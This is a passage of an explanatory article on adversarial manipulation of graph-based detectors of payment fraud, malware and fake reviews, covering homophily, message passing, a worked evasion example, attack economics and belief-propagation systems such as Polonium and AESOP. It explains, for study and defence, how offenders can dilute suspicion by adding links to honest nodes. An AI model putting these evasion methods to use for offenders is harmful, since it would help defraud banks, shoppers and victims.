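# Adversarial manipulation of graph classifiers that detect payment fraud, malware and fake reviews

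## How payments, programs and reviews become graphs

A graph is a set of things, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. Banks, security firms and review platforms keep much of their data in this form because connections tend to reveal offenders. Stolen cards pass through the same shop, paid reviewers praise the same products, and a spying app contains a path from the function that reads the address book to the one that sends messages. A graph classifier is any classifier that uses edges as evidence when it labels something fraudulent or honest, malicious or benign. The people being judged can alter some of those edges, and they profit when the label is wrong. Adversarial manipulation means altering edges to cause a wrong label.

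A small payment graph might have three cards and two shops. Card 1 has paid once at a grocer and once at a phone shop, card 2 has paid three times at the phone shop, and card 3 has paid once at the grocer. Each card and shop is a node, and each payment is an edge, so the graph has six edges, including three between card 2 and the phone shop. A graph that keeps repeated payments as separate edges is called a multigraph. Repeated payments are normal. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) found that in their money-laundering datasets, more than half of the account pairs with any payment from one to the other had several, and those pairs held over 91% of all transactions. An analyst can also draw the same records differently, for example by making each payment a node and linking payments that share a card.

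For a program, the nodes can be its functions. Suppose an app has four: *start*, *draw menu*, *read contacts* and *send message*. *Start* calls *draw menu* and *read contacts*, and *read contacts* calls *send message*. Those three calls are the directed edges of a function call graph. In a control-flow graph, which is one level lower, the nodes are blocks of instructions and the edges show the orders in which the blocks can run.

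A review graph can have both reviewers and products as nodes, or only reviewers, with an edge between any two who reviewed the same product. For example, suppose three paid reviewers, A, B and C, reviewed the same kettle, while D honestly reviewed a lamp and E honestly reviewed a toaster. In the reviewer-only graph, A, B and C form a triangle, and D and E have no edges.

A graph may have several relations, or kinds of edge, and "reviewed the same product" is one example. YelpChi, a standard test dataset of Yelp hotel and restaurant reviews, has 45,954 reviews as nodes and three relations: same author, same product in the same month, and same product with the same star rating. According to *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025), the same-author relation has 98,630 edges, the same-month relation has 1,147,232 and the same-rating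 relation has 6,805,486. These totals appear to count every edge twice, once in each direction. If so, the average review has about two neighbours by the same author and about 148 with the same product and rating.

The YelpChi figures show why it is useful to count a node's degree, the number of edges it has, separately for each relation. If the relations were merged, same-author links would make up little more than 1% of the total. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, makes the same point about payments, where a shared device is stronger evidence of collusion than a single transaction and a model that treats the two alike loses that distinction.

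### Do fraudsters link to fraudsters?

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. The usual measure, set out in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), is the edge homophily ratio:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges between nodes with the same label}}{\text{number of all edges}}$$

In the toy review graph all three edges join paid reviewers, so $h = 3/3 = 1$. Heterophily is the opposite tendency, for linked nodes to differ. (Heterogeneity, a word easily mistaken for it, only means that a graph has several kinds of node or edge.)

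Fake accounts can be expected to show homophily, the tendency to connect to similar accounts, because real accounts have less incentive to connect to fake ones (*Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, 2025). Guilt by association, which scores a node as suspicious because its neighbours are, relies on this expectation. So does belief propagation, an older method that passes such scores along the edges.

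Judging how far the expectation holds is harder than the formula suggests. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) cautions that the ratio depends on the balance between the classes, and that one average for a whole graph can hide very different neighbourhoods. Fraud data show this clearly, because the great majority of nodes are honest and link mostly to each other. The figures below come from *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026). The last two columns give the average share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node.

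| Dataset | Nodes | Fraudulent | Whole graph (*h*) | Fraudulent nodes | Honest nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | reviews | 14.5% | 0.773 | 0.195 | 0.867 |
| Amazon | reviewers of musical instruments | 9.5% | 0.954 | 0.102 | 0.968 |
| T-Finance | financial accounts | 4.6% | 0.971 | 0.543 | 0.976 |

In YelpChi, only 19.5% of a typical fake review's neighbours are fake, although the graph's ratio of 0.773 suggests strong homophily. If edges were drawn without regard to labels and nodes had similar degrees, the share would be about 14.5%, so fake reviews cluster only slightly. On Amazon the measured share is 10.2%, against 9.5% expected by chance, so there is almost no clustering. In T-Finance, fraudulent accounts make up 4.6% of all accounts but more than half of a typical fraudulent account's neighbours. *Normality Calibration in Semi-supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains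 that the T-Finance fraud label also covers money laundering and online gambling.

The low numbers may be partly due to the relation itself, because "same product, same rating" connects a review to every other review that gave the product that rating, fake or honest. They may also reflect camouflage, which means edges or features added on purpose to make a fraudulent node resemble honest ones. A static dataset cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

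### One shared graph, or one graph per program

Classifiers can label nodes, edges or whole graphs, and Bahi says that mixing up these levels often causes confusion when people compare results. The difference matters even more to anyone trying to evade a classifier.

Detectors of payment fraud and fake reviews label nodes or edges inside one big shared graph. A dataset used by Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, covers a single day of transactions at an online retailer and has 2,382,980 nodes (buyers, sellers and credit cards) and 8,101,757 edges. An offender owns a few of the nodes in such a graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, included this limit in their definition of an attack. They distinguish the target, whose label the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes,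 which the attacker can manipulate, and they allow the attacker to add or delete an edge only if at least one end is an attacker node. The target can be a node the attacker does not control, as in their example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the verdict on another.

An edge joins two parties, though, and how much control each has over it depends on the relation. Reviewer A can create a link to D by reviewing the lamp, without D's agreement or knowledge. In a payment graph the sender picks the recipient, so Heijmans and colleagues let their simulated attacker redirect outgoing payments but never change who sent an incoming one. An attacker can't change most of the graph, including the edges among the honest customers with whom the classifier compares the offender.

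A malware classifier takes in one graph per program and gives the whole graph one label. The malware author wrote the whole program and so has no neighbours to contend with. The author can add functions, split them or route calls through intermediaries, and Bahi notes that malware authors do restructure code to get past graph-based detectors. But the program must still work. If the author deletes the call from *read contacts* to *send message* in the toy app, a classifier may well label the app harmless, and that label would be correct because the app no longer steals anything.

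Researchers call an attack realisable if someone can carry it out on the real program, account or payment, and not only on its numerical description. Flipping an entry in a table of edges is always possible on paper, but a change to a program's graph is realisable only if working code with the altered graph exists. For a payment or a review, the offender must have the accounts, money and access needed to add or remove the edge.

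The two settings also differ in training. A shared graph often contains both the labelled examples and the cases to be classified, so, as Zügner and colleagues observe, a manipulated edge can end up in the training data too. A new piece of malware does not change a classifier trained on a separate collection of programs unless someone later adds it to that collection.

### One round of message passing

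A graph neural network (GNN) is a learned classifier that repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. In each repetition, called a round of message passing, the network summarises the current values of a node's neighbours, often by taking their mean, and combines that summary with the node's own value.

In the toy review graph, let each reviewer start with a single number between 0 (looks honest) and 1 (looks fake), derived from things like writing style and account age. A has an unremarkable 0.5. B has 0.9, C has 0.7, and D and E have 0.1 each. Let the new score be the average of a node's own value and the mean of its neighbours, and let the platform flag anyone above 0.5. A's neighbours are B and C, so:

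$$\text{neighbours' mean} = \frac{0.9 + 0.7}{2} = 0.8, \qquad \text{A's score} = \frac{0.5 + 0.8}{2} = 0.65$$

The platform flags A. Now A reviews the lamp and the toaster as well, which adds D and E as neighbours:

$$\text{neighbours' mean} = \frac{0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1}{4} = 0.45, \qquad \text{A's score} = \frac{0.5 + 0.45}{2} = 0.475$$

A escapes detection with the same starting value and the same two accomplices as before. The graph's homophily ratio has dropped from 1 to 3/5. Adding D alone as a neighbour would not have been enough, since it gives a score of about 0.53.

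A's review of the lamp also changes other reviewers' scores. D had no neighbours and a score of 0.1, which rises to 0.3 because A reviewed the same lamp. In a second round, the effect reaches A's accomplices. B now averages over a lower score for A, so B's score is 0.67 instead of 0.71. In general, a GNN with k rounds uses information only from nodes up to k steps away.

The effect of added neighbours depends heavily on a node's degree. If A had started with ten neighbours averaging 0.8, the same two additions would have left its score at 0.59, still above the threshold. Similarly, two extra links in YelpChi would greatly change a review's average in the same-author relation, where a review has about two neighbours, but would barely change it in the same-rating relation, where it has about 148.

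The choice of summary also matters. Bahi notes that a mean discards the number of neighbours, and this loss lets honest neighbours dilute the effect of bad ones. With a sum instead, D and E would raise A's neighbourhood total from 1.6 to 1.8 and make A look slightly worse. Using a sum does not solve the problem in general, because a real GNN works on long lists of features with learned weights, and some of those weights can make an honest-looking neighbour count in a node's favour.

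### The attack problem

A carried out an evasion attack, changing only the input to a classifier that was already trained and stayed fixed. In a poisoning attack, manipulated data go into training, so the attacker also influences the classifier's rule. In the toy case, that would mean influencing the equal weighting of self and neighbours, or the cut-off at 0.5.

Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, give one formula for both. Let $G$ be the original graph, $c$ the node, edge or graph under judgement, $y$ its true label, and $f_\theta$ the classifier with learned parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the truth. For a single case the attacker's problem is

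$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(c, \hat G),\, y\big), \qquad \text{where } \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_j L\big(f_\theta(c_j, G'_j),\, y_j\big)$$

The left half selects, from all permitted altered graphs $\Phi(G)$, the one that most increases the classifier's error. The right half describes ordinary training on examples $c_j$ in graphs $G'_j$. The attack is evasion if those are the original graphs and poisoning if they are the altered ones. Poisoning is usually harder to compute, because every candidate change also changes the classifier the attacker is trying to fool.

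Nearly everything of practical interest is in $\Phi(G)$, including the attack budget, which is the number or total cost of changes that the attacker may make. A needed a budget of two new edges. $\Phi(G)$ can also contain conditions meant to keep the changes inconspicuous. Dai and colleagues cap the number of altered edges and confine them to the target's vicinity, because a sudden burst of new friends, or a friendship with somebody who shares no acquaintances, would look suspicious. Zügner and colleagues require the graph's degree distribution to stay statistically the same. Heijmans and colleagues penalise attacks that alter how often money comes straight back to its sender or returns through a third account, because a bank could monitor those counts.

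Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's internals, and a black-box attacker can at most observe its outputs. Dai and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the classifier's confidence, those who see only the final label, and those who can test some cases but must then manipulate others without testing. Card thieves don't have the bank's model parameters, but Heijmans and colleagues still assume a white-box attacker, arguing that this worst case gives a conservative estimate of how a classifier will fare against weaker attackers. A classifier that withstands a white-box attack should also withstand a less informed attacker with the same budget, but a successful white-box attack does not show that a real offender could find the same changes.

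Adversarial training is the defence that follows most directly from the formula. The defender trains the classifier on manipulated examples, ideally the most damaging ones within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} L\big(f_\theta(\hat G),\, y\big)$$

The platform in the toy example would train on copies of its graph in which paid reviewers already have some honest neighbours. This protects against roughly the attacks covered by the defender's guess at $\Phi(G)$.

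Researchers score attacks and defences by the attack success rate, which is the share of previously detected malicious cases that escape detection after manipulation. They also use AUC and PR-AUC, which summarise how well a classifier ranks malicious cases above benign ones. PR-AUC is more informative when malicious cases are rare. In that case, accuracy, the share of all cases labelled correctly, can be high even if the classifier detects no malicious cases.

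### From spam filters to graph neural networks

The formal study of classifiers with an opponent is older than GNNs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who looks for the lowest-cost disguise that would fool the filter and uses it only if the gain from getting through exceeds that cost. The altered message must also still help to sell something, just as altered malware must still work. The filter's designer then predicts the best disguise and trains a new filter to expect it. In their spam experiments such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one, but they assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter's model. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect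 knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it, an early form of the black-box problem.

Attacks on GNNs followed in 2018, from two groups working in parallel. Zügner and colleagues attacked GNNs that sort scientific papers by topic from their citations and wording. On one citation graph, the share of target papers classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01, even though the classifier was retrained after the manipulation. The attacker had a generous allowance of changes, equal to the target's degree plus two, which was enough to cut every link the paper had and add two more. When the attacker could work only through five of the target's neighbours, the share fell to 0.67.

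Dai and colleagues' attack had a much smaller effect on the retailer's transaction graph. Their attacker could delete a single edge within two steps of the target and saw only the predicted label. Accuracy fell from 88.67% to 85.43%, or about 26 of the 812 test cases. Deleting a random edge lowered it to 87.44%, and trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 85.22%, so the learned attack did nearly as much damage as one deletion could. The drop counts every new error, including honest transactions wrongly labelled abnormal, and the attacker could delete edges that no fraudster would control, so it is not an attack success rate. Dropping random edges during training, a form of adversarial training that takes little computation, raised accuracy under the same attack only to 85.80%.

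## Why these classifiers are worth attacking

Manipulating a classifier pays only if the extra cases that escape are worth more than the manipulation costs. Dalvi and colleagues described spammers in those terms in 2004, and the same sum applies to a stolen card or a paid review. Suppose a manipulation costs $C$ and covers $n$ cases, each worth $v$ to the offender if the classifier misses it. If the manipulation raises the chance of a miss from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it pays when

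$$n\,(p_1 - p_0)\,v > C$$

The case for expecting attacks has five premises. The offender profits directly, and often repeatedly, when the classifier misses a case. The offender also creates part of the classifier's input, and can learn what failed from declined payments, deleted reviews and scanner verdicts. The defender cannot simply tighten the threshold in response, because false alarms affect honest people. One change in a shared graph can move several scores, so accomplices can pool their effort. Even if all five premises are true, an offender may still have an easier option than attacking the classifier.

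### What a missed case is worth

The best figures are for card fraud. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, criminals stole £594.9 million through UK-issued cards in 2025, in 3.78 million cases. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, adds up the losses its members report. Its total includes money that banks later recover but leaves out failed attempts, and each defrauded card counts as one case. The average loss per case was £158, down from £410 in 2015. A single missed card is therefore worth fairly little to criminals, who make their money through volume. Cases rose by 11% in 2025 while losses hardly changed.

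Fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area came to €1.3 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). The report combines the half-yearly returns that payment providers must file, and the two institutions warn that some are incomplete or misclassified. Worldwide, card fraud cost $33.41 billion in 2024, or 6.43 cents per $100 spent, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) from the Nilson Report, a trade publication that surveys more than 2,000 financial institutions and payment businesses. These figures measure what victims, banks and shops lost. Offenders earn less, since somebody who buys a phone with a stolen card still has to sell it.

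Estimates of the harm from fake reviews are older and depend much more on assumptions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made one when it issued a rule against fake reviews. In the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the agency started from $1,119 billion of online retail sales. It added $341 billion for restaurants, hotels and personal services, on the assumption that reviews influence a quarter of their revenue. It then assumed that 10% of products and businesses have some manipulated reviews, and that buyers lose 12 cents of every dollar they spend on those:

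$$0.12 \times 0.10 \times (1{,}119 + 341) \approx \$17.5 \text{ billion a year}$$

The FTC's lower estimate is $6.64 billion, because products with manipulated reviews tend to be cheap. The 12-cent figure comes from a single experiment, which also estimated that buyers would avoid a loss of as little as 4 cents if only some of the manipulation disappeared.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) estimates that fake reviews cause £50 million to £312 million of harm a year in the UK. The consultancy Alma Economics ran a mock shopping site with 4,900 participants and built a simple model of the cost of choosing a worse product. Its estimate covers only the text of product reviews and excludes inflated star ratings and services, which helps explain why it is so much smaller than the American estimate. In the experiment, well-written fake reviews made participants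 3.1% more likely to buy the product, while badly written ones made them 5.3% less likely. A fake review that gets past moderation can keep influencing shoppers until it is removed.

These totals contain no separate figure for malware. UK Finance sorts unauthorised fraud by payment channel, so money stolen through a malicious banking app would appear under cards or remote banking. In a foreword to the same report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that malware has declined as a method of fraud. Payment statistics also leave out spying and most extortion. The argument that malware classifiers are worth attacking therefore rests on scale, since one program that gets past a scanner can run on many devices.

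### What the attacker controls and what comes back

Amazon says in *Creating a trustworthy reviews experience*, a statement with figures up to early 2021, that it had become better at finding connections between dishonest buyers and sellers. It says sellers then increasingly recruited reviewers through social media, which hid the relationship between the accounts. Amazon is inferring that the sellers did this to avoid detection, but hiding links is a sensible response to a detector that looks for them.

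Criminals can also create misleading links without trying to fool a classifier. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted goods on fake social media profiles. When somebody orders an item, the criminal buys it from a legitimate shop with a stolen card and keeps the customer's payment. The purchase links the stolen card to a legitimate shop and, if the shop ships directly to the customer, to an honest person's address.

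Attackers get quick feedback, but it contains little detail. Criminals make small payments to learn which stolen cards still work, and Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* describes this card testing as flourishing in 2025. If a payment is refused, the offender cannot tell whether the owner had cancelled the card, the security code was wrong or the card had suspicious neighbours in the graph. Malware authors with a copy of the scanner are better placed, because they can test a program privately before releasing it.

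Attackers can evade a detector with only crude feedback. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the third-placed team's attack may have been cheaper for a criminal who pays for labour, even though it used more queries.

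### Why the defender can't just tighten the threshold

In the toy review graph, reviewer A escaped detection with a score of 0.475, just under the platform's cut-off of 0.5. The platform could catch A again by lowering the cut-off to 0.47, but it would also flag every honest reviewer with a score between 0.47 and 0.5, and honest people vastly outnumber offenders.

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a classifier detects 90% of the fraud and raises false alarms on 1% of honest payments. It catches 900 frauds and wrongly flags 9,990 honest payments, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

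$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.3\%$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Real fraud is rarer still. In the half-yearly figures from the EBA and ECB, between 0.014% and 0.016% of card payments were fraudulent, or about 150 per million. The same classifier would then catch 135 frauds and wrongly flag about 10,000 payments, so only one alarm in 75 would be correct. (If the European figures leave out blocked attempts, as UK Finance's case counts do, a working detector faces a somewhat higher rate of fraud than this.)

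Honest people already bear some of this harm. American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats* cites an analysis by the payment company Adyen in which half of merchants reported false declines. Honest behaviour can also look suspicious. Amazon gives the example of a product that collects reviews quickly because its seller paid for advertising.

A bank can ask for a passcode before it accepts or refuses a payment, and a platform can send a case to an investigator. The bank can tolerate many more false alarms if each one delays the customer by only a few seconds. The EBA and ECB found lower fraud rates on card payments that had passed strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. But UK Finance says that criminals now trick customers into giving up these codes. So the premise is strong where an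 alarm leads to an automatic refusal or deletion, and weaker where it only triggers a further check.

### One edge, several scores

A's extra reviews also lowered the score of its accomplice B. Such spillover increases $n$, the number of cases that a manipulation covers. Suppose some extra edges raise a stolen card's chance of escaping detection from 30% to 50%, and a missed card brings in £158, the average UK loss. For one card, the edges are worth 0.2 × £158, or about £32. If the same edges protect 100 cards equally well, they are worth £3,160. The probabilities are invented and £158 is generous, but the example shows why a manipulation can be worthwhile for a group when it would not be for one person.

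Pooling can also increase the risk that a stricter threshold flags honest reviewers. D, an honest reviewer of the lamp, had a score of 0.1 before A reviewed it. If all three paid reviewers post reviews of the lamp, D's score rises to 0.4 after one round. A platform that lowers its threshold to catch the group then comes closer to flagging D.

Fraud appears to be concentrated. In Adyen's data, 5% of identities account for 58% of the value of fraud. This is consistent with groups sharing resources, but it does not show that shared edges lowered anyone's score.

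Shared links also expose the group, because investigators who catch B can follow B's links to A. Amazon says it uses subpoenas and investigations to trace wider networks this way. A careful group would therefore share honest neighbours and as little else as possible. The premise of shared links does not apply directly to malware, where each program has its own graph. A malware author instead saves effort by applying the same change to many programs.

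### Who uses graph detection in production

Amazon says it uses GNNs against dishonest reviewers and sellers. Its *Behind the scenes* explains that deep graph neural networks help the company remove offenders or flag suspicious activity for investigation. Amazon's *Robust Proactive Controls* describes using GNNs to monitor the store from the moment somebody tries to register a selling account. The company blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023 and more than 275 million in 2024. Its statements do not give the number of those reviews that were honest or the share that the GNNs caught.

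This shows that one very large retailer uses the technique. It is weak evidence that banks or antivirus companies do, because their data and legal duties differ. Amazon also combines its GNNs with language models, sign-in records, customers' reports and human investigators, so these other checks may still catch a reviewer who evades the GNN.

### Cheaper ways to steal

An offender may find it easier to get another stolen card than to disguise the first one well enough to beat the classifier. The supply of stolen cards is large. UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2.77 million compromised card numbers to their issuers in 2025. For a lone thief, replacing a blocked card may well cost less than the £32 that the disguise was worth in the example above.

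Criminals can also deceive the victim. When account holders authorise a payment themselves, the bank sees the right customer, often on the usual device. UK losses to such scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 5%, to £703.4 million. In Europe, manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. The EBA (2025) warned of criminals who manipulate legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent payments. Payment Expert's *Visa warns scams near $1bn as fraudsters pivot from systems to people* (2026) reports Visa's explanation that better technical defences are pushing offenders towards people.

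Card fraud also seems to concentrate where checks are weaker. The EBA and ECB found that the fraud rate on card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be compulsory, was about seventeen times the rate on domestic payments. Other differences between the two kinds of payment could explain part of the gap.

This objection is serious, and it may be decisive for a classifier that judges only the payer. But a deceived victim still has to send the money to an account, and an account that the offender uses repeatedly collects payments from strangers. A classifier that judges recipients can use those edges. Criminals often rely on money mules, people who let others move money through their accounts, and UK Finance counted 12,438 disrupted mules in 2025. Likewise, a new review account has no incriminating links, but it also lacks a history that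 would make it look honest, and an offender who discards accounts after one review has to keep making new ones.

### Do attackers need the mathematics?

Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who computes gradients, which show how a classifier's score would respond to small changes in its input. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers work differently. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found none that stemmed from such calculations. They then obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks that still worked.

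They also complain that researchers attack a model, while criminals face a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system from repeated queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The response is also delayed, which makes it hard for a spammer to tell what caused it. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

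*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, raises the same objection. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real gradient attacks, so it does not add an independent search for them.

The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients has gaps. A phishing page that the detector confidently accepted would not be among the 9,000 uncertain samples, and a fraud that nobody notices does not enter an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves write "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they discuss whether real attackers compute gradients. Their criticism weakens the case for expecting gradient-based attacks much more than the case for expecting attacks at all. A paid reviewer, for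 example, can guess without computing gradients that reviewing a few popular products will look normal.

### Are links harder to fake than text?

One can also argue that the graph is the hardest part of the evidence to manipulate, because the offender cannot commit the offence without creating an edge. A paid reviewer can write anything but has to attach the review to the client's product. A thief has to send the money somewhere, and a spying app has to pass the stolen contacts to the code that sends them out.

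The UK study supports this view. Alma Economics trained a classifier on known fake reviews from private Facebook groups where sellers buy them, and applied it to 2.1 million reviews on nine shopping platforms. Reviewers shared between products predicted fake reviews better than the text did. The consultancy thinks this is because fake reviews now read like genuine ones, while a small pool of people still writes most of them. It estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake. That estimate depends on the fakes resembling those in the Facebook groups. A seller who spread the work over more reviewers would probably be harder for the classifier to detect.

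The argument is right that an offender cannot remove the edge that delivers the fraud. But the offender can add edges, as A did to escape while keeping its links to B and C, or divide the deliveries among more accounts. Both take more effort than rewording a review, so links are probably stronger evidence than text, though offenders can still manipulate them. As text becomes less informative, platforms have to rely more on links, which makes links more rewarding to manipulate.

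### AI tools and the cost of adapting

Official and industry sources say that AI has made fraud cheaper to run. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, estimated in a 2026 assessment that AI-powered fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to Roya News' *Financial Fraud Costs the Global Economy Billions in 2025*. INTERPOL also described emerging AI agents that can plan and carry out whole fraud campaigns, from collecting data on victims to demanding payment. Because the estimate covers fraud in general, we can't tell from it how much of the extra profit comes from evading detectors.

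AI makes some parts of a graph easier to fake than others. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that criminals use synthetic identities and faked selfies to get past identity checks when they open accounts. This makes new nodes easier to create, and generated text does the same for plausible reviews. Neither technique provides accounts with years of ordinary purchases or makes payments free. But an offender with more accounts can spread the same number of suspicious edges more thinly, and an agent that can run a campaign could also try variations and drop the ones that fail. INTERPOL's warning, as reported, covers planning and execution but does not document agents probing a graph classifier.

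Defenders use AI too. The Nilson Report credits it with helping to lower card fraud from 6.58 to 6.43 cents per $100 between 2023 and 2024. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, says that criminals are using AI to scale up scams. Yet Visa's losses from enumeration, in which criminals use software to guess valid card details by trial and error, fell by 16% year on year, and Visa attributes the drop largely to its own blocking. Enumeration depends on repeated feedback from the payment system, so the drop means that AI had not made that kind of probing more profitable overall on Visa's network.

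## Guilt by association: scoring a node by its neighbours

Guilt by association is any scoring rule under which a node's score rises when a neighbour's score rises and everything else stays the same. The detector starts with known labels for some nodes, or with rough prior scores, and spreads that information along the edges to the rest. GNNs often learn something similar, but their learned weights don't have to make a node's score rise with a neighbour's.

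The rule relies on homophily. Let $a$ be the share of a typical fraudulent node's neighbours that are fraudulent, and let $b$ be the same share for an honest node. If each neighbour counts as a separate piece of evidence, then for a node with $m$ fraudulent and $n$ honest neighbours

$$\frac{P(\text{fraudulent})}{P(\text{honest})} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{m} \left(\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right)^{n}$$

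In T-Finance, the graph of financial accounts, $a$ is 0.543 and $b$ is 0.024. One fraudulent neighbour multiplies the odds of fraud by about 23, which raises the probability from 4.6% to about 52%. In YelpChi, where $a$ is 0.195 and $b$ is 0.133, one neighbouring fake review raises the probability only from 14.5% to about 20%. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, the links would carry no information. If $a$ were smaller than $b$, a fraudulent neighbour would make fraud less likely, the opposite of what the rule assumes.

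Under this formula, an offender can escape detection by adding links to trusted nodes or removing links to known offenders. In T-Finance, each honest neighbour multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.47, so four of them almost cancel one fraudulent neighbour. Having very few links of any kind also helps, because the score then stays close to the prior.

### From antivirus software to review sites

Most of a node's neighbours are usually unlabelled too, so the detector has to estimate their scores as well. Belief propagation does this in rounds. Each node starts with a prior probability of being bad. In every round it sends each neighbour a message, which is a pair of probabilities for that neighbour's label. The message combines the node's prior with the messages from its other neighbours. It leaves out the recipient's own last message so that the recipient's evidence isn't sent straight back to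 it. After the last round, the detector multiplies each node's prior by all its incoming messages to get its final probability.

The antivirus company Symantec began using this method in August 2010, in a system called Polonium. Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011) describe the graph in *Polonium*. Its nodes are 48 million computers and 903 million program files, and each of its 37 billion edges links a computer to a file on it. They reasoned that computers with a good reputation are more likely to have good files. Each computer started with a reputation based on its use, and each known file started with a near-certain label. An unknown file started with a better score if many computers had it.

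For files on at least four computers, one round detected 84.9% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the good files. Six more rounds raised detection only to 87.1%. For files on two or three computers, detection was 48%, too low to be usable. Symantec's experts also labelled a sample of files from customers' computers by hand, and concluded that Polonium had raised the detection rate of the company's existing methods by ten percentage points.

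Some malware authors were already keeping the degree of their files low. About 850 million of the 903 million files each appeared on only one computer. Chau and colleagues believe these were either malware altered for each victim or legitimate programs that change during installation. Altering each copy defeats scanners that look for known files and also leaves each copy with only one edge. Polonium partly makes up for this by giving rare files a lower starting score, at some risk of flagging legitimate programs that few people use.

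*Guilt by Association* (Tamersoy, Roundy and Chau, 2014) presents Symantec's next system, AESOP, which links two files to each other if more than half of the computers that have either file have both. Its graph, built from a sample of 11.9 million computers and 43.4 million files, contains 1.66 million files known to be good, 47,956 known to be bad and 1.09 million without a label. It also contains 3.26 million nodes that represent groups of files, so that the system doesn't have to store every pair.

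The most telling test used 18,771 files that Symantec had not labelled when the researchers took the sample but did label within three months. AESOP detected 99.6% of the malicious files with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which means it missed three of the 774 malicious files and wrongly flagged one or two of the 17,997 good ones. A week after the sample was taken, Symantec's existing systems, including Polonium, still had no label for 79% of those malicious files. AESOP's coverage was limited, however, as more than 40 million of the 43.4 million files had no links or connected only to other unlabelled files and so dropped out of the graph. Neither the Polonium nor the AESOP study simulated an attacker who tries to change the graph.

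*Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects* (Akoglu, Chandy and Faloutsos, 2013) introduced FraudEagle, a system for finding fake reviews. Its graph has reviewers and products as nodes, and each review is an edge with a positive sign for praise or a negative sign for criticism. Suspicion cannot simply pass from a reviewer to a product, because praise from a fraudster suggests a poor product, while criticism from a fraudster may mean a good product with an unscrupulous competitor. FraudEagle needs no labelled examples, and the paper reports that it exposed fraudulent bots in a large database of app reviews.

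SpEagle, a later extension of FraudEagle, makes each review its own node, between the reviewer and the product. It also gives reviewers, reviews and products prior scores based on other evidence. SpEagle was much more accurate than FraudEagle at finding both fake reviews and the people who write them, though computing the priors took considerably more time.

### A score worked out by hand

Ordinary belief propagation may never settle in a graph with loops, and it has to store messages for every edge. A simplified version, linearised belief propagation, replaces the messages with a single score per node. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, chose it as the target of their attack. The scores satisfy

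$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{q} + (A \odot W)\,\mathbf{p}$$

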